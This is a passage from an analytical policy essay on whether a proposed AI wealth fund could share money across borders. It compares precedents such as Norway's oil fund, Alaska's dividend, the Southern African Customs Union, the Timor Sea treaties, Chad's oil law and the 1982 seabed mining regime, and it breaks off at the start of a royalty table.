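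The government refused to hand over the excess. According to Halland and Mork's *Norway should cede its war windfall to Ukraine* in the Kyiv Independent, ministers said that many market forces had set the price, that Norway had helped Europe by supplying more gas, and that the profits belonged in the fund for future generations of Norwegians. Halland and Mork answered that European customers had little choice but to pay, because Russia had cut off their gas and they had not yet built enough terminals to import it by ship. They added that the spending rule exists to keep the Norwegian economy from overheating, and that money sent straight to Ukraine could not overheat it.

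Halland and Mork are right about overheating, but this doesn't fully answer the ministers' point about saving, because a krone sent to Kyiv will not be available to a Norwegian in 2070. They reply that a Russian victory would harm future Norwegians more than a smaller fund would. Their case therefore rests on Norway's own interest as well as on what it owes Ukraine.

In autumn 2025 the European Union was considering a €140 billion loan to Ukraine based on frozen Russian assets, and Belgium, where most of the assets are held, wanted other countries to share the risk. Halland and Mork now made a cheaper proposal, that Norway guarantee the loan and pay only if the arrangement failed. Deshayes reports in *Will ‘war profiteer’ Norway come to Ukraine’s financial rescue?* that several Norwegian parties, including allies of the government, liked the idea. Finance Minister Jens Stoltenberg, a former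 head of NATO, said that guaranteeing the entire amount was "out of the question". In December the EU failed to agree on the plan and decided to borrow €90 billion itself.

When war with Iran pushed up energy prices in spring 2026, members of the European Parliament again asked Norway to give more to Ukraine. Stoltenberg replied that the fund was worth five times as much as Norway's remaining oil and gas, so Norway could lose more from falling share prices than it would gain from higher oil prices, according to Euromaidan Press' *EU Parliament press Norway to boost Ukraine aid from energy profits*. The fund lost about 1.3 trillion kroner in value in the first quarter. It had more than recovered by the end of June, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *The investments*.

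Norway did eventually give a large amount through its ordinary budget. The Norwegian government's *Norwegian support to Ukraine and neighbouring countries* lists the yearly sums:

| Year | Support, billion kroner | Running total as a share of the 1.3 trillion estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10.7 | 1% |
| 2023 | 19 | 2% |
| 2024 | 27 | 4% |
| 2025 | 85 | 11% |
| 2026 | 85 | 17% |

In the two years when Norway earned the extra income, it gave away about 2%. The government has proposed another 85 billion kroner for 2027, which would bring the total to 24% of that income. The support through 2026 equals about two-thirds of the students' lower estimate of the war's effect on gas income in 2022.

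These payments are very large for a national budget. The 85 billion kroner for 2027 is about $9.2 billion, or $1,640 per Norwegian. Each American would give up less, $981, if Sanders's fund paid everyone in the world equally. All parties in Norway's parliament endorsed the support program. But Norway borders Russia and has an obvious interest in Ukraine's defense, so its voters had a reason to pay that they wouldn't have for Malawi. The money also came out of the state budget rather than out of checks to individual Norwegians.

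### Alaska's dividend

Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly cash dividend from part of the Alaska Permanent Fund's earnings. Voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's royalties from oil and other minerals into the fund. Lawmakers can spend the fund's earnings but not its principal.

To receive a dividend, a person must have lived in Alaska for the whole previous calendar year and intend to stay. Children and immigrants with permanent residence qualify. A Kenyan nurse with a green card in Anchorage gets the same payment as a neighbor who was born there. If the neighbor moves to Ohio for good, he stops receiving it, although he is still an American citizen. The dividend therefore excludes most Americans and most foreigners.

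Alaska originally planned to pay larger dividends to long-term residents. Under a 1980 law, each adult would have received $50 for every year of residence since Alaska became a state in 1959. The first payment would have been $1,050 for someone who had lived there since statehood and $50 for someone with one year of residence. Ronald and Patricia Zobel, who had moved to Alaska in 1978, sued. In *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), the US Supreme Court struck down the plan by eight votes to one for violating the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Alaska had argued that it was rewarding people for their past contributions to the state. The Court rejected this as a legitimate purpose because the same reasoning would let a state ration schools or police protection by length of residence. Alaska then switched to equal payments. The ruling protects newcomers but gives people who live elsewhere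 no right to a dividend.

For more than three decades Alaska calculated the dividend with a formula based on the fund's earnings over five years. Then a collapse in oil prices left the state, which has no income tax, with a large budget deficit. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for that year's dividend, cutting it from roughly $2,050 to $1,022.

A state senator, Bill Wielechowski, and two former legislators sued to restore the rest. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in *Wielechowski v. State*. Alaska's constitution generally forbids lawmakers from reserving state revenue for a purpose in advance, and the court found that the 1976 amendment had made no exception for dividends. The legislature must therefore approve the money every year, regardless of the amount the formula produces, and the governor can veto it.

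| Year | Payment per resident |
|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 |
| 2016 | $1,022 |
| 2017 | $1,100 |
| 2018 | $1,600 |
| 2019 | $1,606 |
| 2020 | $992 |
| 2021 | $1,114 |
| 2022 | $3,284, including $662 for energy costs |
| 2023 | $1,312 |
| 2024 | $1,702, including about $300 for energy costs |
| 2025 | $1,000 |

Under the old formula, which is still in Alaska law, each resident would have received about $3,800 in 2025. Lawmakers instead approved $1,000, the same amount as the first dividend in 1982, although prices had more than tripled since then. The fund's earnings have also paid for public services since 2018, so larger dividends leave less money for schools and road repairs.

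Cutting the dividend was unpopular. Mike Dunleavy won the 2018 election for governor after promising to pay it in full and make up for the earlier cuts, but the legislature did not approve the money. Alaskans could vote against the politicians who had cut their payments, yet the payments stayed below the amount set by the formula. A Kenyan with a share of an American AI dividend would have even less protection, because she couldn't vote in American elections.

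### Kuwait's loans to other countries

The Kuwait Fund for Arab Economic Development is the nearest thing to a resource fund for foreigners. It is a state development lender, separate from the sovereign wealth fund that holds Kuwait's savings.

Kuwait created the Kuwait Fund for Arab Economic Development in December 1961, six months after becoming independent from Britain. Iraq had claimed Kuwait as its territory within days of independence, and the Soviet Union had blocked Kuwait's application to join the United Nations. Many Arab nationalists also thought that oil wealth should serve all Arabs, not just the few who lived where the oil was. Kuwait was tiny, rich and poorly defended, so it had good reason to make itself useful to its neighbors. The fund started with 50 million Kuwaiti dinars, then about $140 million. It lent only to Arab countries until 1974, when it began lending to developing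 countries everywhere.

The Kuwait Fund has since committed more than $20 billion to over 100 countries, mostly as low-interest, long-term loans for projects such as roads, power stations and irrigation, along with some grants. A loan's benefit is smaller than its face value because the borrower has to pay it back. For example, a government that borrows $100 million at 2% interest instead of 10%, and repays $5 million of the principal each year for 20 years, saves $8 million in interest in the first year and $84 million over the life of the loan. The money goes to governments, so people such as farmers benefit only if the projects reach them.

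These loans are small compared with Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund, which holds around $1 trillion, about 50 times as much as the Kuwait Fund has committed in more than six decades. The lending also had political limits. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, Kuwait cut off aid to governments that had sided with Iraq, including those of Jordan and Yemen.

Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi set up similar lenders in the 1970s. These lenders show that an oil state can share money abroad for decades without a treaty requiring it. But Kuwait paid partly because it needed allies, and it chose the recipients. The United States has less need to buy protection from its neighbors, so its nearest equivalent would probably resemble the AI export program, with cheap credit for countries whose support it wants.

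### A fund built on AI shares

Norway claimed its continental shelf in 1963, before anyone had found oil there, so the companies that came later had to accept the state's terms. OpenAI and Anthropic, however, already have owners. The US government could take shares in these companies, as Sanders proposes, or ask for them as a gift, but *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron 2026) cites a report that Altman has privately denied planning to give the government 5% of OpenAI. If the government bought shares instead, it would have to borrow the money because it runs a deficit, whereas Norway invests a surplus.

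An oil company that objects to Norway's 78% tax can leave, but it can't take the oil field. An AI company's most valuable assets are its models, its chips and its staff's knowledge, which can all be moved abroad. Moving would still be difficult, because data centers take years to build, employees may not want to uproot their families, and export controls restrict where the best chips can go. A one-time transfer of shares, backed by rules against moving, might therefore work for existing companies. It would do less to stop founders from starting new AI companies in other countries.

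AI companies are also an unreliable source of cash. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Even profitable technology companies tend to reinvest their earnings. Cameron calculates that the 5% yearly payout in Sanders's plan is roughly ten times the usual dividend on their shares. If dividends came to 0.5% of the shares' value, Sanders's fund would have to sell $315 billion of shares to pay out the full $350 billion.

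Those sales would gradually reduce the government's control. Selling 4.5% of its shares every year would cut a 50% stake to just under 48% after one year and about 32% after ten, regardless of the share price. Cameron concludes that the government can use its shares to regulate AI companies or to raise money, but can't keep doing both. He is right over the long run, though an owner with 32% of the votes would still have a lot of influence. The government could instead make the companies pay larger dividends, but they would then have less to invest in the growth that is supposed to make the fund valuable.

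Norway's fund also protects the country against a fall in the oil price, because it turns oil money into shares in thousands of other businesses. A fund that kept only AI shares would lack that protection, and if those shares lost half their value, a 5% payout would halve too. The fund could sell AI shares and buy a mixture of others, as Norway would, but it would then give up its votes in AI companies faster. AI has one advantage over oil, because a company can sell the use of a model without using it up. If AI companies become steadily profitable, a fund could make its payments from their dividends for as long as they stay ahead of their competitors.

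Until then, the payout from an AI fund would probably vary a great deal, and lawmakers would have to decide whose payments to cut in a bad year. If they approved the money annually, as Alaska's lawmakers do, they could remove a share for foreigners, who can't vote against them.

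## Which arrangements for sharing money across borders have lasted?

South Africa has shared its customs revenue with four smaller neighbors since 1910, through apartheid and the change to democracy, although their people can't vote in its elections. Its National Treasury budgeted R78.4 billion for these payments in 2026/27, or 3.7% of the country's tax revenue. The four neighbors, Botswana, Eswatini, Lesotho and Namibia, have about nine million people in total, so the payments come to around R8,700 per person, or roughly $500. Sanders's fund would give each person $42 if it paid everyone in the world equally.

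### Southern Africa's common pool

The five countries form the Southern African Customs Union (SACU). They trade freely with one another and charge the same tariffs on goods from outside. A car for a buyer in Botswana may arrive by ship in Durban, where South African officials collect the duty, so the members need a way to divide the money. They pool their customs duties and their excise duties, which are taxes on products such as alcohol, tobacco and fuel.

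SACU's *Trade Facilitation and Revenue Management* sets out the formula for dividing the pool, which comes from a 2002 agreement:

- Each country's share of the customs duties equals its share of the goods that members import from one another.
- Each country's share of 85% of the excise duties equals its share of the union's total output.
- The other 15% of the excise duties is development money, and countries with lower output per person get more of it.

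Suppose the pool holds R60 billion in customs duties and R50 billion in excise duties, and R7.5 billion of the excise duties is set aside for development. South Africa buys about 20% of the goods that members import from one another, so it gets R12 billion of the customs duties. If it produces 90% of the union's output, it gets R38.25 billion of the remaining R42.5 billion in excise duties. If it also gets a fifth of the development money, which is R1.5 billion, its total is R51.75 billion, or 47% of the pool.

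South Africa pays in far more than that. Its contributions averaged 97.4% of the pool between 2010/11 and 2022/23, according to the South African Reserve Bank's *Unpacking the Southern African Customs Union's common revenue pool distribution* (2024). The table shows 2022/23.

| Country | Paid in, 2022/23 (billion rand) | Received, 2022/23 (billion rand) |
|---|---|---|
| Botswana | 1.0 | 18.2 |
| Eswatini | 0.3 | 5.8 |
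| Lesotho | 0.3 | 5.4 |
| Namibia | 1.8 | 14.2 |
| South Africa | 131.2 | 34.5 |

The two columns have different totals because SACU pays out on a forecast and corrects the error two years later.

Some of this money would go to the smaller countries under any fair rule, since they buy imported goods too. According to Daily Investor, the accounting firm PwC found that South Africa takes around 82% of the union's imports from the rest of the world but only about 20% of the trade between members, which is what the customs formula counts. PwC estimated that the subsidy cost South Africa about R47 billion in 2023/24. Based on PwC's own percentages, the figure seems closer to R38 billion, the difference between 82% and 20% of the R62 billion in customs duties.

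In return, South African manufacturers can charge more in the other member countries, because the common tariff raises the price of foreign goods. Suppose a foreign refrigerator costs R5,000 and the tariff adds R1,000. A South African manufacturer can charge a shopper in Gaborone, Botswana's capital, R5,900 and still undercut the import. The shopper pays R900 more than the world price, and Botswana collects no duty because the refrigerator came from inside the union. The customs formula compensates countries that buy a lot from other members because, according to SACU, most imports within a customs union come from its more developed members.

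South Africa also has security reasons to share money with its neighbors. The apartheid government agreed to more generous terms in 1969, when it had few allies in Africa. A democratic government has less need to pay for good relations, but it would still suffer if its neighbors could no longer pay their nurses and police, and many of their people would probably move to South Africa to find work.

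In 2010 South Africa's Treasury considered the payments an unnecessary strain on the budget, and the five countries' leaders agreed to review the formula, according to Freight News' *Members to review Sacu revenue sharing formula*. The same formula was still in force in 2024. Under the 2002 agreement the members make decisions jointly, so South Africa can't change the formula by itself. It could leave the union, but its manufacturers would then risk losing protected markets.

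The payments have lasted, but they aren't steady. The smaller members received R63.4 billion in 2020/21, R43.7 billion in 2022/23, and R79.8 billion in 2023/24. Eswatini's finance minister, Neal Rijkenberg, called the receipts "volatile and externally determined" in a speech quoted in Swazi Daily News' *Eswatini projects E10.4 Bln in SACU receipts*. His government saves some of the money in good years.

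### Oil and gas in the Timor Sea

Timor-Leste, a small country north of Australia, became independent in 2002 with little income apart from the oil and gas under the sea between the two countries. Their governments disagreed about where the boundary lay, so they shared the revenue from a joint area. They had separate terms for Greater Sunrise, a large gas field that lies partly outside that area.

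| Treaty | Timor-Leste's share of the joint area | Timor-Leste's share of Greater Sunrise |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 90% | About 18% |
| 2006 | 90% | 50% |
| 2018 | All revenue from its oil and gas fields | 70% or 80% |

Timor-Leste's share of Greater Sunrise was at first only about 18%, because it was entitled to 90% of the joint area, which contained just 20.1% of the field, according to Offshore Energy's *Timor-Leste scraps sea treaty deal with Australia over oil, gas reserves*. Under the 2018 treaty, Timor-Leste gets 70% if a pipeline takes the gas to its own coast and 80% if the gas goes to Australia, according to the Australian foreign ministry's fact sheet *Australia and Timor-Leste Maritime Boundaries* (2018).

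Timor-Leste's 90% share looks generous only if the joint area belonged to Australia. Scheiner (2018), in *The Timor-Leste-Australia Maritime Boundary Treaty*, argues that a line halfway between the two coasts, the usual rule in modern law, would have put nearly all of the area's oil and gas on Timor-Leste's side. If that line was the rightful border, Australia was taking 10% of its neighbor's oil. Scheiner works for La'o Hamutuk, a Timorese group that campaigned for the halfway line. He estimates that by 2018 Timor-Leste had received about $21.4 billion from the joint area and Australia $2.4 billion, which it did not have to give back.

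Timor-Leste improved its terms by using international law. Australia had withdrawn from binding procedures for settling sea boundaries two months before Timor-Leste's independence. But the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea also provides for compulsory conciliation, in which a state can force its neighbor to take part, though the conciliators can't impose a result. In 2016 Timor-Leste became the first country to use it, and after 13 negotiating sessions the two sides agreed on a boundary.

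Australia gave up less than the new percentages suggest, because by the time it signed, the governments had already collected more than 97% of the expected revenue from Bayu-Undan, the joint area's last producing field. Greater Sunrise, discovered in 1974, has still produced nothing, so Timor-Leste's 70% share of its revenue has yet to pay anything. Timor-Leste's petroleum minister expects the first gas in 2034 or 2035, according to Asian Oil and Gas' *Greater Sunrise Gas Project Targets 2029 Investment Decision* (2026). In October 2026 the Australian company Woodside agreed to sell its third of the project to Timor-Leste's state oil company, which must now find billions of dollars to develop the field. The IMF has warned that Timor-Leste's petroleum savings could run out in the late 2030s, according to the Lowy Institute's *Greater Sunrise*.

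The sharing worked while oil and gas were flowing because neither country could earn much without the other's agreement. Companies were reluctant to spend billions on a field if they didn't know which government could tax it. Once production began, the two governments divided the revenue by a fixed percentage and didn't need to approve a new payment each year.

### Chad's law on oil money

Chad was one of the world's poorest countries when oil companies led by ExxonMobil decided to drill there and build a pipeline through Cameroon to the sea. In 2000 the World Bank agreed to help finance the project, and in return it wanted Chad to spend the oil money on reducing poverty. The deal tested whether an outside institution can make a government keep a promise about who benefits, although the money would stay in Chad rather than be shared between countries.

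In 1999, Chad passed the law the Bank wanted. Of every $100 in royalties, $10 would go into a fund for future generations, $5 to the region that produced the oil, and about $72 to priorities such as health and education. The companies would pay the revenue into an account in London, and the Bank could stop withdrawals from it. A committee that included members of Chadian civil society would review the spending.

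Oil began to flow in late 2003, earlier than planned, and prices soared. In December 2005 Chad amended the law without the Bank's consent and abolished the fund for future generations. It also added arms spending to the list of priorities, according to critics in GlobalCapital's *No oil on troubled waters*. The Bank froze the London account and suspended its loans a week later. In a new deal in July 2006, Chad promised to spend 70% of its whole budget on priority areas, but it missed that target by a wide margin. In September 2008 Chad repaid the $65.7 million it still owed on the project, and the Bank's part in its oil industry ended.

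The Bank lost leverage over Chad as the government's annual revenue rose from about $112 million in 2000 to more than $2 billion in 2008. The debt Chad repaid was worth about 12 days of that income. *The World Bank Group Program of Support for the Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development* (2009), by the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, blames the failure mainly on the government's lack of commitment. It also says the rules were too rigid and focused too little on how well Chad spent the money. Chad's government blamed the threat from rebels and the war in neighboring Darfur.

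The evaluators still concluded that the Bank had done some good. They thought that without the Bank, the companies would still have built the pipeline, but with weaker protection for the environment and for people along the route, and that Chad would have spent less on the priority areas. But most measures of the quality of Chad's government got worse.

### European Union cohesion funding

The European Union makes much larger transfers between countries. Its cohesion policy pays for things like roads, job training and business support, mainly in poorer regions. The European Commission's *9th Cohesion Report shows that Cohesion Policy continues to narrow the gaps* puts the policy's budget at €392 billion for 2021 to 2027, or €56 billion a year. In the less developed member states, this funding equals 51% of public investment, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to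 COM(2024)149* (2024).

Ten countries joined the EU in 2004, most of them formerly communist. Output per person in the countries that have joined since 2004 rose from 52% of the EU average to nearly 80% in 2023. Cohesion money probably helped, but these countries also gained free access to a huge market, foreign investment, and the right to work in richer countries. A simple comparison over time can't separate these causes.

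Richer EU members have reasons to pay. German companies can sell to Polish customers without tariffs and build factories in Poland, and some of the money for a Polish motorway goes to German construction firms. Richer countries also receive cohesion funding for their own poor regions.

EU law makes the payments hard to stop partway through a budget period. Member governments must agree unanimously on a budget framework that normally lasts seven years, so each has a good idea of what it will owe. The EU's Court of Justice can rule against a government that withholds money. In 2022 it found that Britain had failed to collect and pass on enough customs duty on cheap Chinese clothes and shoes, and Britain paid more than €2 billion even though it had already left the EU. Governments that receive money can also be penalized, as Hungary was in December 2022, when the other governments suspended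 about €6.3 billion of its funding because of concerns about corruption.

This system is also limited because its contributors can leave. Campaigners for leaving the EU made the cost of membership a central issue in Britain's 2016 referendum, and the EU lost one of its largest net contributors when Britain left. The transfers continued because the other members made up the difference.

The payers are now trying to reduce their contributions again. The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament clashes with Council over budget cuts in long-term plan* (2026) reports that a draft budget for 2028 to 2034 would set spending at 0.97% of members' national income, compared with the 1.11% they agreed in 2020. The Fondation Robert Schuman's *Cadre financier pluriannuel 2028-2034* (2026) describes plans to cut farm and cohesion money in favor of defense and competitiveness. Leaders met in Brussels on November 26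 and 27, and Euronews' *What now for the EU budget after a chaotic, inconclusive summit?* (2026) reports serious doubt about whether they will reach a deal by the end of the year.

If EU governments don't agree on a new long-term budget, the EU treaty keeps the previous year's spending limits in force, although some programs would still need new laws. In Alaska, by contrast, nobody receives a dividend unless lawmakers approve the money.

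People outside the EU have less protection. Malawi, for example, has no say in the EU budget, which a member state such as Poland can veto. The draft budget for 2028-2034 would cut the European Commission's proposed total by 10% and its proposed funding for work abroad by 21%, according to The New Union Post's *Costa's 2028-2034 MFF nego box further cuts Global Europe* (2026).

### Promises to the whole world

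COVAX, set up in 2020 to share COVID-19 vaccines fairly, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but didn't reach its first billion until mid-January 2022. Rich governments had ordered vaccines for their own people before COVAX had the money to compete. COVAX also relied on a manufacturer in India, whose government stopped most exports in spring 2021 because infections were soaring there. Many of the doses that rich countries donated arrived late in the year, some close to expiry. COVAX had delivered nearly two billion doses when it closed at the end of 2023, but vaccines save fewer lives when they arrive after the worst wave.

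In 2009 rich countries promised to provide and raise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries deal with climate change. The OECD counted $83.3 billion in 2020 and $115.9 billion in 2022, when the rich countries first met the goal, two years late. They had never agreed how much each of them would pay. A government that gave too little could therefore say that others should give more, and nobody could prove that it had broken its word. The total also overstates how much donors gave, because more than two-thirds of the public money in 2022 was loans. In 2024 governments set a new goal of $300 billion a year by 2035, again without fixing each country's share.

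In 1970 the UN General Assembly called on rich countries to give 0.7% of their national income in foreign aid, and most have never done so. Preliminary OECD figures show that aid from its main group of donors fell by nearly a quarter in 2025 after inflation, to about $174 billion, or 0.26% of their combined income. The United States accounted for most of the drop, because Trump froze aid on his first day back in office and closed the main American aid agency in July 2025. Britain, Germany and France made cuts too, partly to save money or spend more on defense. The OECD expected a further, smaller fall in 2026. Governments mostly approve aid year by year, which makes it easy to cut.

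Even after these cuts, aid was worth about three times as much as the EU's annual cohesion funding. It has lasted for more than sixty years, but because it is voluntary, recipients can't count on getting the same amount next year.

### Asking companies to share

The Cali Fund resembles a voluntary AI windfall scheme more closely than any of these government pledges. Scientists publish the genetic sequences of plants, animals and microbes in open databases, and companies use them to develop products such as medicines and cosmetics. In 2024 governments agreed that large companies that profit from this data should contribute money to protect nature, with at least half of it going to indigenous peoples and local communities. The argument for the fund is very similar to the claim that AI companies owe something for the shared knowledge in their training data.

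The suggested payment is 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue. A company with $10 billion in revenue and $2 billion in profit would pay $20 million by the first measure or $10 million by the second. The fund's designers said it might raise $1 billion a year. It opened in February 2025, and by October 20, 2026 it had received $7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). The money came from three small companies, including TierraViva AI, which gave $1,000.

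No country has a law that rewards companies for paying, so a company that contributes takes on a cost that its competitors avoid. Companies also want to know how the fund will spend their money, and they worry that individual countries will charge them again for the same data. The drug industry's international federation objects that the scheme overlaps with existing law and is based on a misunderstanding of how the federation's members use genetic data.

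Governments discussed these problems at a UN conference in Armenia in October. One open question in the COP17 Presidency's *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)* was whether companies should pay on all their revenue or only on products that use the data. The conference president's draft decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, kept the suggested rates and proposed temporary certificates for companies that pay. It would allow early payouts once the fund reached $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had collected.

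The World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement would give companies a stronger reason to share. Member states adopted the agreement in May 2025 but left its most disputed part, a system for sharing pathogens and the products made from them, for a later annex. Under this system, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would sign contracts giving the WHO access to 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic emergency, with at least half of that donated.

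Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline for the annex, and the talks were extended. They have disagreed about what companies should owe outside an emergency and whether anyone could use the data without signing a contract. The agreement can't open for signature until governments adopt the annex, and it then needs 60 ratifications. The United States, which left the WHO in January 2026, is not taking part.

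A smaller scheme for influenza already works similarly. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because it expected companies to turn them into vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. Governments settled the dispute in 2011 with an agreement under which companies that use the WHO's influenza network help to pay for it. Together they contribute about $28 million a year, which is tiny for the drug industry but about 4,000 times what the Cali Fund received in its first 20 months. Flu vaccine makers need new samples from the network every year, whereas companies can download genetic sequences without paying anyone.

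### Which features go with lasting payment?

The table compares the main cases by four features that might explain why some payers keep paying and others stop. Mutual dependence means the payer would lose something important if the arrangement ended.

| Arrangement | Automatic payment | Mutual dependence | Outside enforcement | Payer knew its cost in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern African Customs Union | Yes, by formula | Strong | Weak | Formula only | Payments since 1910 |
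| Timor Sea | Yes, from production | Strong | Weak | Percentage only | Lasted while fields produced; terms revised |
| EU cohesion funding | Mostly, within a long-term budget | Strong | Strong | Yes | Payments for decades |
| Chad's oil law | Partly, through the London account | Strong, then weak | Strong at first | Percentage only | Changed about two years after oil flowed |
| COVAX | No | Weak | None | No | Less than half of target by the deadline |
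| Climate finance | No | Weak | None | Total only | Goal met two years late |
| Foreign aid | No | Weak | None | Yes | Long-lived, but cut sharply in 2025 |
| Cali Fund | No | Weak | None | Suggested rate | $7,085 |
| Pandemic Agreement's sharing system | Planned, by contract | Moderate | Planned, by contract | Share of output only | Not in force |

Payments across borders have lasted where they were automatic and the parties depended on each other. The customs union, the Timor Sea treaties and EU cohesion funding have both features. Chad's arrangement had both to some extent until the country became rich enough to manage without the World Bank.

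Outside enforcement matters less than one might expect. South Africa pays its neighbors even though no outside court makes it do so, while the World Bank could freeze Chad's account and still could not hold Chad to their agreement. Enforcement seems to work best in the EU, where governments also want to keep the other benefits of membership.

Knowing the cost in advance doesn't seem to be enough to make an arrangement last, either. Governments know exactly how much aid they have budgeted and still cut it, while South Africa keeps paying its neighbors without knowing what it will owe them in five years. A predictable cost may still help a government accept an arrangement, but these cases can't test that well because most of them start after the governments had agreed.

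Nine cases, chosen because they are well known, can't prove much about causes. The three lasting arrangements all involve neighbors, so geography might explain their success. They also all combine automatic payment with mutual dependence, so they can't show whether either would be enough alone. The influenza scheme suggests that dependence can work between distant partners, but it involves little money. Royalties from mining the deep seabed could test automatic payment between countries that don't depend much on each other. Automatic payment could also be a result of a government's commitment rather than the cause of it, since a government that already intends to keep paying has less reason to resist an automatic formula.

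An AI fund could copy the automatic formula fairly easily, for instance by sending a fixed percentage of every dividend abroad, but the dependence would be much harder to copy. South African companies would lose customers if the customs union collapsed, while American voters and AI companies would lose very little if they stopped paying people in Malawi.

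## What happened to the plan to share the wealth of the deep seabed?

On November 1, 1967, Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, spoke to the General Assembly for more than three hours and proposed a treaty to make the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind. Under this principle, no state may own an area or its resources, and any use of them must benefit everyone. Cooper's *A Framework for the Common Heritage Fund* quotes Pardo's call for mining "with particular regard to the needs of poor countries".

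Pardo thought that an international agency in charge of the seabed could have at least $5 billion a year for poor countries by 1975, or roughly $50 billion in today's money. Governments created an agency in 1994, but by December 2026 it had shared no money from mining, because nobody had mined the international seabed commercially.

Miners are mainly interested in polymetallic nodules, lumps of rock containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. The crew of HMS Challenger, a British research ship, first found them in 1873, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). Most lie in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico.

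The principle was popular at first. In 1970 President Nixon proposed a treaty under which mining royalties would help developing countries. That December the General Assembly declared the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind by 108 votes to none, with the United States in favor. But coastal states were also claiming more of the sea, and they eventually won rights to the resources within 200 nautical miles of their coasts, and often farther out. Those waters hold nearly all of the world's offshore oil. Pardo's estimate had assumed much narrower national zones, so the wealth left to share was far smaller than he had expected.

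### The bargain of 1982

Part XI of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea contains the rules for the international seabed. All rights in the seabed's minerals belong to mankind as a whole, and the International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, acts on mankind's behalf. A company can mine there only if it has a contract with the Authority and a member state sponsors it.

Developing countries feared that by the time they could afford to mine, foreign companies would have taken the best sites. The Convention therefore gave the Authority its own mining company, called the Enterprise, and a way to reserve sites. A company that wants a site must propose an area large enough for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal estimated value. The Authority reserves one part for the Enterprise or developing countries, and the company gets the other. Because the company doesn't know which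 part it will get, it has no reason to make one of them worse.

Member states had to finance the Enterprise's first mine, half through interest-free loans and half by guaranteeing its debts. Mining companies had to sell the Enterprise their technology on fair commercial terms if it could not buy an equivalent on the open market. Developing countries that planned to mine a reserved site could demand the technology under the same conditions.

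The Convention also set what mining companies would pay. A company could pay 5% of the value of its metals for ten years and 12% after that, or choose a lower charge plus a share of its profits. Under the first option, a company with sales of $1 billion a year would pay $50 million a year at first and $120 million later. Article 140 requires the Authority to share the financial benefits equitably, with particular attention to developing countries.

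### Why the United States refused

When the Convention came to a vote in April 1982, 130 countries supported it and 17 abstained. The United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela voted against it. In July President Reagan announced that the United States would not sign.

Reagan accepted most of the Convention, including its rules on navigation, but not Part XI. He objected to the forced sale of private technology and to limits on how much companies could mine, which protected countries that produced the same metals on land. He also thought the United States would have too little influence over the Authority, since three-quarters of the members could eventually change the mining rules without American consent. Another objection was that some of the money might go to national liberation movements. His main objections did not include the basic idea of paying royalties to help poor countries.

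Britain and West Germany did not sign either, while France and Japan signed but held back from ratifying.

Congress had already set its own terms for sharing the money in the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, which let American companies mine in international waters under US licenses until a treaty took effect. They would pay a 3.75% tax on a fifth of the metals' market value, or 0.75% of the full value. A company with $1 billion in sales would owe $7.5 million, compared with $50 million under the Convention.

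The tax would go into the Deep Seabed Revenue Sharing Trust Fund, and the United States could use it to pay what it owed under a future treaty. If the country had not joined a treaty within ten years, Congress could spend the money on something else. The tax expired in June 1990 before anyone had mined, so the fund never received any revenue from it, and Congress repealed it in 1997. The licensing rules are still in force, so a company can seek an American license today without owing any royalty for other countries.

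### What the 1994 agreement changed

By late 1993, 60 countries had ratified the Convention, enough for it to take effect a year later. Nearly all were developing countries. Without the industrial powers, the Authority would have had little money and few companies to regulate. Metal prices were also low, so mining seemed far off and governments seemed to have little to lose by making concessions. In July 1994 governments adopted an implementation agreement that rewrote much of Part XI.

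| Subject | 1982 Convention | 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The Enterprise | Members finance its first mine | No duty to finance it; it must start with joint ventures |
| Technology | Companies must sell it on fair terms | Buyers look for it on the open market |
| Production | Limits to protect mines on land | No such limits |
| Payments | Fixed rates | The Authority sets rates similar to those for mining on land |
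| Reserved sites | For the Enterprise or developing countries | Kept, but the original company may apply if the Enterprise leaves a site unused for 15 years |
| Sharing | Equitable sharing of proceeds | Kept |

Germany, France, Japan and Britain joined the agreement within three years. President Clinton signed it, but the Senate has never approved it. In 2012, 34 senators declared their opposition, just enough to block the two-thirds vote needed for approval.

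The duty to share survived, but a single country can delay the rules for carrying it out. The rules need a recommendation from the Authority's Finance Committee, which decides by consensus and includes the five largest contributors to the budget. The 36-member Council must then agree to them by consensus.

The Enterprise still exists, but mostly on paper. The International Seabed Authority's *Report of the Finance Committee* (2026) recommends a total budget of $794,500 for it over 2027 and 2028, which would cover a small office but not a mining operation.

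### How much would each country get?

The Authority still has to set its royalty. Under one leading option, a company would pay 2% of the value of its metals for the first five years and 6% after that. This option comes from a financial model that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built for the Authority.

*Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area* (Bombaka and Tippet, 2026) applies these rates to six hypothetical nodule mines. From 2036 to 2056, when all six are running at full capacity, they would sell about $16 billion of metals a year, in 2018 dollars. The Authority would collect $963 million of this. After it spent $13 million on its own administration and, on the paper's assumptions, $241 million on compensating developing countries whose mines on land lose income, $709 million would remain, or about 9 cents a year for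 each person in the world.

The table shows what some countries would receive each year. The last column uses current populations.

| Country | 2028–2030 | 2031–2035 | 2036–2056 | Per person, 2036–2056 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
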